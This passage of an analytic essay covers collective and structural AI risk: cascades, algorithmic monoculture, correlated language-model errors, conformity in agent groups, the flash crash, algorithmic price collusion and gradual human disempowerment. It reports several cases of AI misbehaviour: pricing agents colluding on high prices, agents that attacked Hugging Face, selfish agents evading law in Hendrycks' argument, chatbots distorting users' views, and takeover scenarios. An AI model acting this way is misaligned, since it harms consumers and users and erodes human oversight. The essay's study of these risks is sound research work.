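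A more accurate source doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an AI system is right 70% of the time and all eleven judges adopt its answer. Each judge's accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. The group would gain only if the system were right more than 75% of the time.

### How an information cascade starts

Sensible people can also lose their independence by watching each other. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), the economist Abhijit Banerjee imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. General knowledge slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 of the 100 have private information that B is better. The one person whose information favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person's information favours B, but the first person's choice cancels it out, so she falls back on general knowledge and also picks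 A. Everyone else ends up at A too, although together they had overwhelming evidence for B.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described the same process in the same year and called it an informational cascade. In a simple version, people decide one after another whether a product is good. Each person has a private hint that is right 60% of the time and sees earlier people's choices but not their hints.

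1. The first person follows her own hint.
2. The second person can work out the first one's hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume that he follows his own.
3. If the first two chose alike, the third person has two hints from them and only one of her own. She follows them whatever her own hint is.
4. Her choice therefore tells the fourth person nothing new, so he is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

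The first two hints are both right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time. In the other 48% of cases they cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. A cascade therefore settles on the right answer in 36 out of 52 cases, or 69%. (If undecided people toss a coin instead, as in the original paper, the figure is 63%.) A cascade has a 97% chance of starting by the tenth person, and once it starts, more people add no accuracy.

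Cascades are also fragile, because everyone knows they may rest on very little evidence. If someone publishes a single hint that points the other way, the next person whose own hint also disagrees with the crowd will trust their own hint, and people's choices will start to reveal their private information again. In a bank run, by contrast, a depositor who learns that the bank is sound may still do best to join the queue.

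It is still unclear whether talking helps a group. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) reports that, in experiments, social influence can improve a group's performance by letting people find better answers, or damage it by destroying independent information. The paper reports more agreement that how members interact matters more than how clever they are.

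### One algorithm for everyone

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical crops that one disease can wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a monoculture can do harm even without a shock like that disease. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both firms, which is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the remaining applicant it ranked highest.

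A small example with three applicants, only one of them outstanding, shows how this can go wrong. A recruiter's chance of producing a given ranking halves for each pair of applicants in the wrong order, while the algorithm's is multiplied by 0.45. This is the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. A recruiter then puts the outstanding applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 61%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

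| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But if both use it, each has a 43.9% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, compared with 44.2% if both keep their recruiters. The chance is lower because two recruiters give her two separate chances, whereas if the shared algorithm ranks her last, both firms pass her over. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the version of the AI race in which a developer's best outcome is to overtake a careful rival.

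The loss is tiny, and a slightly more accurate algorithm would remove it. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists for any level of human accuracy, under two fairly mild conditions, but they do not prove that such cases are common or that the losses are large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that the total loss in a related hiring market is limited, and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Even where the total loss is small, though, an applicant whom the shared algorithm ranks low may find no job at all.

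### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

If different models made unrelated errors, firms could avoid monoculture by buying from different suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the published answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to about 14,000. When two models in the smaller group both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. In the larger group, it was 42% compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

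Some wrong answers are tempting, so random choice is too easy a benchmark for judging how often models make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead compared how often each pair of models agreed on wrong answers with how often the other models in the study did so on the same question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement between pairs drawn from 38 models still averaged well above 0 on ten sets of test questions.

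The same study offers a way to find models that fail more independently. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's, adjusting for which characters the models used. Shared failures averaged 0.167 among the pairs whose text was most alike by this measure and 0.086 among the least alike. Similarity in the answers' meaning made almost no difference. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a team of dissimilar models performs better.

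A test of legal knowledge suggests that voting among AI models can add little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions with four possible answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time and the worst 57.7%. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best model alone. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. Shared errors probably explain much of the gap, although some questions are hard for every model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that the group had knowledge it failed to use, because 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer about as often.

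Shared errors also make it less reliable to have one model check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging weaker models overrated them, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Agreement between models from different companies doesn't prove that their answer is correct either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models compared, from OpenAI and Anthropic, got the same six of 46 difficult science questions wrong. That sample is very small, and flaws in the questions may explain some of the overlap.

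The effect on hiring seems mixed. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate real CVs for 30 jobs, then simulated markets in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if firms chose applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. When firms also competed for applicants, those who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the top-rated applicants could choose among several offers. Firms did best with the newest models, which were more alike but also more accurate.

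### Sameness in writing and ideas

Open-ended work has no single right answer, so the concern is that people will consider fewer possibilities. Tieman and Markou found that all their models' answers were close in meaning, with distances between 0.16 and 0.39 on a scale where 0 means the same. They did not compare the models with people, but Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did. It found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

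The sameness can carry over to people who use AI. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch examined ideas for a toy made from a brick and a fan. Among participants who used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people working separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people who worked without it had no such overlap. Each of the nine ideas may have been good on its own, but none of the nine people could have noticed the repetition without seeing the others' ideas.

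This is a loss for a group that is searching for something, such as a safety team listing ways a system might fail, though it hardly matters for a routine letter. If ten analysts ask the same model, they may all come back with the same list.

### AI agents that follow the majority

Models can also influence each other directly. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of AI agents, with every agent in a group running on the same model. The study used nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration" to "cats" and "dogs". The main experiments used 50 agents. At each step, one agent saw a list of what all the others currently supported and had to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. It received no arguments and no reminder of its own earlier opinion.

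Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. The chance that an agent chose A closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning toward A. This is the S-shaped response from the hoarding example, and β is its steepest slope. As in that example, a group can have two stable resting points only if the slope exceeds 1 somewhere. The leaning must also be weak enough.

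With β = 2, for instance, a leaning of up to about 0.27 is weak enough. At h = 0.2, an agent who sees an even split chooses A 69% of the time, so a group that starts evenly divided normally ends up with A. But if more than about 72% of the agents support B at the start, the group tends to settle at about 94% support for B.

De Marzo and colleagues found that such a trap was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B model, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with a small version of GPT-5. Gemma agents could get stuck on either side of a dispute about gender identity and biological sex, but they always came back to favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however the group started.

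They then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. In the gender dispute, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of 50 ordinary ones, and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

A calculation based on the formula predicted these tipping points fairly well. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, it takes about 20 stubborn agents to turn 50 ordinary ones. De Marzo and colleagues say that fewer than 10% can be enough in some cases. Yang and Sandberg cite an experiment with people in which a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change a social convention. They add that such minorities can rescue a group, as the scientists who first warned about the ozone layer did.

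The study's experiments don't fully support its title. "Misaligned" here means only that a group ended up against its own usual leaning, which need not be harmful or even mistaken. An agent that sees only a list of opinions also has little to go on except the majority. Agents in real use exchange plans and arguments, as the evaluation group METR found in the crowd of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Each agent also normally sees only some of the others. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's (2025) *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, agents that chose their own contacts preferred well-connected members and those who shared their politics or religion. These preferences might give a few popular agents great influence or shelter a dissenting minority.

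The result still matters for safety testing, because a developer who questions one agent at a time would not discover that a group can get stuck. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that learn from each other, since bad habits can spread as quickly as useful skills.

### The flash crash of 2010

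The best-documented failure of interacting programs is still the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their explanation that September. Traders were already nervous that afternoon when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

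High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The program used high volume as an indicator of plentiful buyers, but much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands. The mistake resembles a cascade, in which people read more information into others' actions than the actions contain.

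The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover. But many individual shares went on to trade at absurd prices, some as low as a cent, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Others have disputed how much of the crash the fund's program caused. The exchange's operator, CME Group, objected that the order was legitimate and made up only a small part of the day's trading. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change their usual pattern of trading when prices fell, which suggests that programs behaving normally can make an abnormal situation worse. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next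 year. But he had reportedly switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest fall, and many economists doubt that he was the main cause.

If Sarao's deception was essential to the crash, the case fails the goodwill test. But the feedback between the programs didn't depend on bad intentions, and it could have amplified an honest order in the same way. Programs that set shop prices also react to each other, but trading programs do it too fast for anyone to step in, so the safeguard had to be automatic. The case is limited as evidence about catastrophes because the market recovered quickly and exchanges can cancel trades, which isn't possible with something like a missile launch.

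### When AI improves a group's judgement

AI can also make groups wiser. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people six forecasting questions and let them consult an AI assistant. People with either of two advanced assistants made forecasts that were 24% to 28% more accurate than those of people with a weaker assistant that gave no predictions. The researchers found no consistent sign of a loss of diversity that would damage the crowd's combined forecast, though six questions are too few to rule it out.

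AI can also help as a mediator. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), a language model read the opinions of small groups in Britain and drafted statements that their members might all accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. This is evidence that the groups agreed more, but not that their views became more accurate, since pressure to conform also makes a group less divided. Such pressure is less of a concern here because participants wrote down their own views first and could criticise the draft.

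Groups of people do well under similar conditions. Conversational Leadership's *wisdom of crowds* describes an experiment in which people made their own estimates and then agreed on an answer in groups of five. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the original estimates. Discussion let members correct each other, and a mistake in one group could not spread to the rest because the groups did not talk to one another.

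In the example of the eleven judges, the group's accuracy depends on how it uses advice. When all the judges adopted the answer of an AI system that was right 70% of the time, the majority was right 70% of the time. If they instead vote on their own evidence and then count the system's answer as two extra votes, the group is right 79% of the time, provided the system's errors are independent of theirs. This is better than the judges or the system could do alone, because the same advice now adds to the judges' information instead of replacing it.

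AI is more likely to help a group if it adds information the group lacks, if people form their own views before they see its answer, and if somebody can check the result before the group acts on it. It is more likely to do harm if everyone consults the same system first, or if systems respond to each other faster than people can follow. How people see the system also matters. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which programs were better than people at getting a partner to cooperate, but lost this advantage once the partner knew they were programs.

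These conditions become harder to maintain as AI improves. A group whose adviser is right 95% of the time should usually follow the advice, so its members have little reason to keep practising their own judgement. A thousand hospitals that rely on such a system would make fewer mistakes in total than they do now. But when the system is wrong, all of them could be wrong on the same day, and there might be nobody left who is used to working out the answer independently.

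## Structural risk: competition and the gradual loss of human influence

A hospital may stop training its doctors to work without an AI system just to keep its costs in line with those of other hospitals. This is a structural risk because a new director would face the same budget and would probably make the same choice. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) sorts such risks by what comes first in the chain of causes.

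Kilian uses the term "antecedent structural causes" for social conditions that lead to a hazard from AI. One of his examples is the custom among programmers of publishing their work freely. This has served software well, but a developer who publishes a powerful AI model in full gives it to hostile states and criminals at the same time as everyone else. They can strip out its safety training, and the developer cannot recall it.

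In antecedent AI system causes, the technology comes first and changes society, as in the nuclear deterrence example. Kilian's other main case is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which he thinks gradually push users toward more extreme content. The evidence for this is weaker than he suggests, and he often appeals to what is "widely believed". In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. The users saw different content, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The study doesn't rule out a slower effect, or one on society as a whole.

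Kilian's last class is deleterious feedback loops, in which each development provokes the next. For example, China removed barriers between civilian research and its military, which increased American distrust. The United States then restricted China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions created a black market and sped up China's own chip production.

Kilian admits that sorting cases this way is a chicken-and-egg problem. He also counts the use of AI to design a bioweapon as a system cause, although a person has to intend that harm. The classes help analysts decide where to look for causes, but they don't show how much harm results. We need a case where someone has measured the harm, and the best one so far concerns prices.

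### How programs can keep prices high without being told to

Many shops, petrol stations and landlords let software set their prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes the concern, which emerged around 2015, that independent pricing programs may learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. The programs need not exchange messages, and nobody has to tell them to cooperate.

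Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing to supply. Each sells 100 − 2p + r units a day, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If each sets the price that earns it the most given the other's price, both charge $33.33 and earn about $2,222 a day. If both charge $50, each earns $2,500. A shop that cuts its price to $37.50 while its rival stays at $50 earns about $2,812 that day, a gain of $312. But if the rival retaliates and both prices fall to $33.33, each shop earns $278 a day less than it did at $50. Two days of these lower earnings outweigh the gain from the price cut, so a shop that expects retaliation does better to stay at $50.

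A program can discover this by trial and error. In a method called Q-learning, it keeps a score Q(s, a) for every price a that it might charge in every situation s, such as yesterday's pair of prices. After each round it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. If undercutting usually leads to retaliation, the situations that follow it have low scores. The program therefore lowers the score for undercutting despite the immediate profit, and it needs no concept of a rival or an agreement to do so.

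Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) tested such programs in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two simulated sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competing firms. With four sellers, the figure was still 56%. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. This suggests the programs had learned to retaliate, rather than simply failing to learn to compete.

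The programs learned very slowly, though, needing about 850,000 rounds on average in the main experiment. At one price change a day, that would take more than 2,300 years. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but only if it could simulate its rivals well. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the stability of the high prices depends on timing and on what the programs can observe. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices stayed much closer to the competitive level if programs also calculated what they would have earned at prices they had not charged.

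### Evidence from petrol stations and newer programs

There is also some evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also reports. A 2020 version of the study put the rise at 28% and found that it began about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase. If the software had merely become better at judging what drivers would pay, those stations should have gained too.

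However, Assad and colleagues could not see which stations used the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices, so they probably misclassified some. Stations may also have adopted the software when they already expected higher margins. To reduce this problem, they relied on how widely each station's brand had adopted the software elsewhere. Even if the software did raise margins, we cannot tell from the study how. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites work by Brown and MacKay showing that all sellers' prices can rise when one seller gets faster pricing technology, perhaps because nobody gains from a price cut that a rival will match within minutes.

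Later research suggests that programs may not need to learn retaliation to keep prices high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines sellers that estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the price that looks best. Suppose the program at each of the two shops ignores the other shop, and their prices happen to rise and fall together. When both add $1, each shop loses two customers but gains one from the other, so it sells only one unit fewer. Each program therefore estimates that adding $1 loses one sale, although it would lose two if only one shop raised its price, and so it charges $50. It then sells the 50 units it predicted, and its sales give no sign that it could earn more by charging less. If the shops had changed their prices at different times, the programs would have estimated the lost sales correctly and competed.

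Language models may also make slow learning less of an obstacle. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that companies can use them without costly training for a particular market. In a study it discusses, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were. The markets were simulated, with very few sellers and no way for new competitors to enter. *Who Leads and Who Collects* adds that in nearly all research on the subject, every company uses the same algorithm, which may make it easier for the companies to settle on high prices.

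Algorithmic pricing can harm customers even if every program does what its owner asked and no owner intends to collude. Such harm is hard to address under competition law, which generally requires an agreement. The German case may not be structural in the strict sense used by Shah and colleagues, because changing one station's software would apparently have prevented the rise. But anyone who took over that station would have had the same reason to use the software. The case also provides little evidence about whether people lose influence over machines, since the owners presumably welcomed the extra profit and could switch the software off.

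### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which even the owners may lose their influence. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them.
2. AI removes that need.
3. Competition rewards whoever replaces people with AI.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
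5. Eventually people cannot win their influence back.

No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Each could do exactly what its user asked.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep institutions responsive to their interests partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and boycotting a company. They also do so without trying, because institutions cannot run without them. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending and workers receive about 60% of national income. Shops stock coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. States need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies have been limited by their need for living people to spread them.

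Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. They argue that these governments tend to be less responsive. Economists and political scientists disagree about this. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for reliance on oil and minerals to bring authoritarian rule. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a government becomes somewhat less dependent on its citizens. But Norway still needs its citizens' taxes and work, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a government needed neither.

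Pensioners are another possible counterexample, because democracies spend large sums on them although most no longer work. Votes, family ties and a sense of obligation must therefore influence government spending too, as Kulveit and colleagues would accept. But we can't tell how long that influence would last in a country where hardly anyone worked, since today's taxpayers support pensions partly because they expect to receive one.

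### Will AI remove the need for people?

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because it could compete with people across nearly all mental work, including the jobs displaced workers would otherwise move into.

People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60. If AI raises output to 500 and doubles total pay to 120, workers' share falls from 60% to 24%. Workers can buy twice as much, but businesses have less reason to cater to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford even necessities, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

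But the other 380 must belong to somebody. If households own the AI companies, directly or through pension and public funds, they remain the customers the economy serves. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and that some systems may effectively own themselves. This argument is more convincing about people losing control than about them losing income, since many savers already receive money from funds they don't understand. The worry is greater for people who own nothing and would depend on the state.

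Kulveit and colleagues also say that workers' share of US income has been remarkably stable for over a century. That supports their account of the economy so far, but it also means the change they predict had not yet appeared where one would first look for it. Rising wages wouldn't refute their prediction either, because in one model they present, wages rise for a while before collapsing. A better early test would be whether people who lose work to AI find other work at similar pay.

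### Does competition reward replacing people?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gave an earlier version of this step. In Hendrycks's story, people check an AI system's work carefully at first, but stop after months without a mistake. Later they give it vague goals and access to bank accounts, and companies that refuse to do the same lose to those that do. Hendrycks also expects competition to favour selfish AI agents, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told to obey it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require AI agents to be selfish.

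Competition does not always remove human checks. Suppose a company pays someone $5 to review each decision an AI system makes, and 1% of decisions contain an error that would cost the company $1,000. Each review saves the company $10 on average, so dropping it would lose money. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, each review saves the company only $1, and competition favours dropping it. But if each error also costs outsiders $9,000, the review still prevents $10 of harm on average in total. A law that made the company pay for the outsiders' losses would give it a reason to keep the reviewer. Kulveit and colleagues are right that rules on employing people are currently much heavier than rules on using AI, but governments can change this.

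Rules may fail even in organisations that follow them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues from three technological disasters that a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, without negligence or malice. Because its cases are all disasters, it cannot show how often organisations with the same habits avoid one. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends the argument to government, predicting that institutions will see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and eliminate it. This prediction is theoretical and concerns conditions around 2049.

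Research on how people use chatbots gives a little direct evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, though these were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment, so training a model to please users might make the problem worse. But the study measured what a conversation could lead to and did not follow the users afterwards. A bad conversation with a chatbot is also not the same as a loss of influence over the economy or the state. The paper suggests the two could be linked, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output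 drifts from human values.

An assistant can also take influence away from someone other than its user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), simulated AI assistants helped one person in a small grid world shared with a bystander. Depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander lost influence over what happened next in 27% to 96% of the settings. Making the assistant more capable did not always make this worse. A grid world is far simpler than an economy, but the result shows that serving each user perfectly does not guarantee a good outcome for everyone, and that an assistant's objective can make a large difference.

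### Do the losses reinforce each other?

Governments can regulate markets and culture can restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can just as easily influence each other for the worse. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one part of society can also create one in another. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost their job, people keep an income, but the government no longer needs their taxes and they come to depend on its goodwill.

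Whether this leads to catastrophe depends on how strong the links are. Suppose each point of influence that people lose in the economy costs them a points in politics, and each point lost in politics costs them b more points in the economy. An initial economic loss of 10 points then grows to

10 / (1 − ab).

If a and b are both 0.5, the total loss is 13.3 points. If both are 0.9, it is about 53. Losses that reinforce each other can therefore still stop if ab is below 1, but if ab is 1 or more, they continue until people have no influence left. Kulveit and colleagues describe many links between institutions but do not estimate their strength, so we don't know which of these cases is closest to reality.

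### Could the loss become irreversible?

Past governments that abused their people still depended on them, so the people kept some influence and the worst regimes eventually failed. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could end this dependence. A state with automated police and soldiers might predict and prevent protests, and its laws might become too complicated for citizens to understand. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) similarly argues that very capable AI would remove the delays and frictions that have given societies time to recover from their mistakes.

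This step has the weakest support. If AI systems still obey the people in charge, those people could give influence back to others, and the problem would be that a few humans hold too much power. If the systems don't obey anyone, the problem is loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues have in mind a third possibility, in which every system is obedient but no company or state dares to step back alone because its rivals would overtake it. That might last a long time, but it is the same kind of problem as a race, which treaties or laws can sometimes end. To show that the loss would be permanent, one would have to explain why no treaty or law could ever work here.

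It may also be hard to tell how far the process has gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a clear formal definition of gradual disempowerment and warns that people might not detect it until they had given up authority. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture still comes from people. These figures would show how much AI does but not whether people have lost control, since a manager who can take back a delegated decision still controls it. A more informative test would be whether people can still overrule AI systems in practice, how long this takes and what they lose by doing so.

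### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe results from one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

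Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake media have ruined public debate, hackers exploit insecure household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

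*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups accumulated disruptions and gradual disempowerment together as "gradual loss of control", but they are quite different. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, nothing has to trigger the loss of control or collapse, and the economy could boom throughout. Backup generators would help in Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulated disruptions, but they wouldn't help people whose government no longer needed its citizens. The final phase of her scenario also starts with an attack, so ill will may explain the blackout, while the earlier damage explains why society can't recover.

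Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. The pandemic is evidence that harm can spread rapidly, but not that it would be permanent. Connections between countries also helped the world recover, because scientists could share data and companies could ship vaccines.

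Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would combine. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and that regulators could watch for critical thresholds. But she leaves open where these thresholds lie, and without knowing that, a regulator may not be able to distinguish a society close to collapse from one in temporary difficulty. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI to prevent decisive catastrophes, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings to prevent accumulative ones. This proposal does not depend on knowing the thresholds. Better security for household devices, for example, would be worth having even if civilisation was never at risk.

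### Would people resist?

Jedlička accepts that gradual scenarios improve on stories of sudden takeover, but he objects that in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, losses lead to further losses and society moves toward disaster without serious opposition. He calls this technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt.

Jedlička gives several examples of people who did not simply adapt to new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI, and other opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage training data. Jedlička adds that many of the workers whom AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be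 better able to organise.

He also expects countries to differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both how companies use AI and what people say about it. People may therefore lose influence in one country but not in another. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that states that rely on people will fall behind those that rely on AI. But a country can be poorer than its neighbours for a long time without losing its independence, so their claim that the loss would be global depends on AI-run states being able and willing to coerce the others.

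Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair to both papers. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and stop it, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to turn policy and opinion against those who tried. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account their resistance leads governments to watch them more closely. Still, neither paper gives a serious account of resistance that succeeds.

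This could change the outcome. Suppose that for every point of influence people lose, they organise and win back r points. The total loss in the earlier calculation becomes

10 / (1 − ab + r).

If a and b are both 1.1, people lose all their influence when nobody resists, but if people win back half a point for every point lost, the loss stops at about 34 points.

But r is unlikely to stay the same. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If union members produce 80% of a company's output, they can halt most of its business, but if AI produces nearly everything, a strike may barely affect the company. People would then be less able to resist at a time when they had more reason to.

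Jedlička's examples fit this pattern. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and mechanisation continued. Jedlička says the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. The screenwriters, whose work the studios still needed, won contractual limits on the use of AI. These cases suggest that resistance is likely but succeeds mainly while people still have something their opponents need.

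### The social singularity

If resistance works best early, it matters whether people act before AI has replaced them. Jedlička's idea of a social singularity concerns this possibility. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far that it transforms the world. A social singularity is a break in society that occurs when people expect this point and respond strongly enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed, so ordinary protests and delays don't qualify. It could come long before the expected technology and might even prevent it, which would make the prediction of a technological singularity self-defeating.

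The concept is difficult to test because Jedlička doesn't say how large a change has to be before it counts, and he thinks the timing of such upheavals is nearly impossible to predict. Opposition to American data centres in 2026 blocked or delayed many projects, but it is unclear whether this has redirected AI development. People may also oppose a data centre because they worry about their electricity bills. Researchers could compare places where AI has eliminated similar numbers of jobs but where people have heard different amounts about its future dangers. If expectations themselves contribute to opposition, it should be stronger where people have heard more about those dangers.

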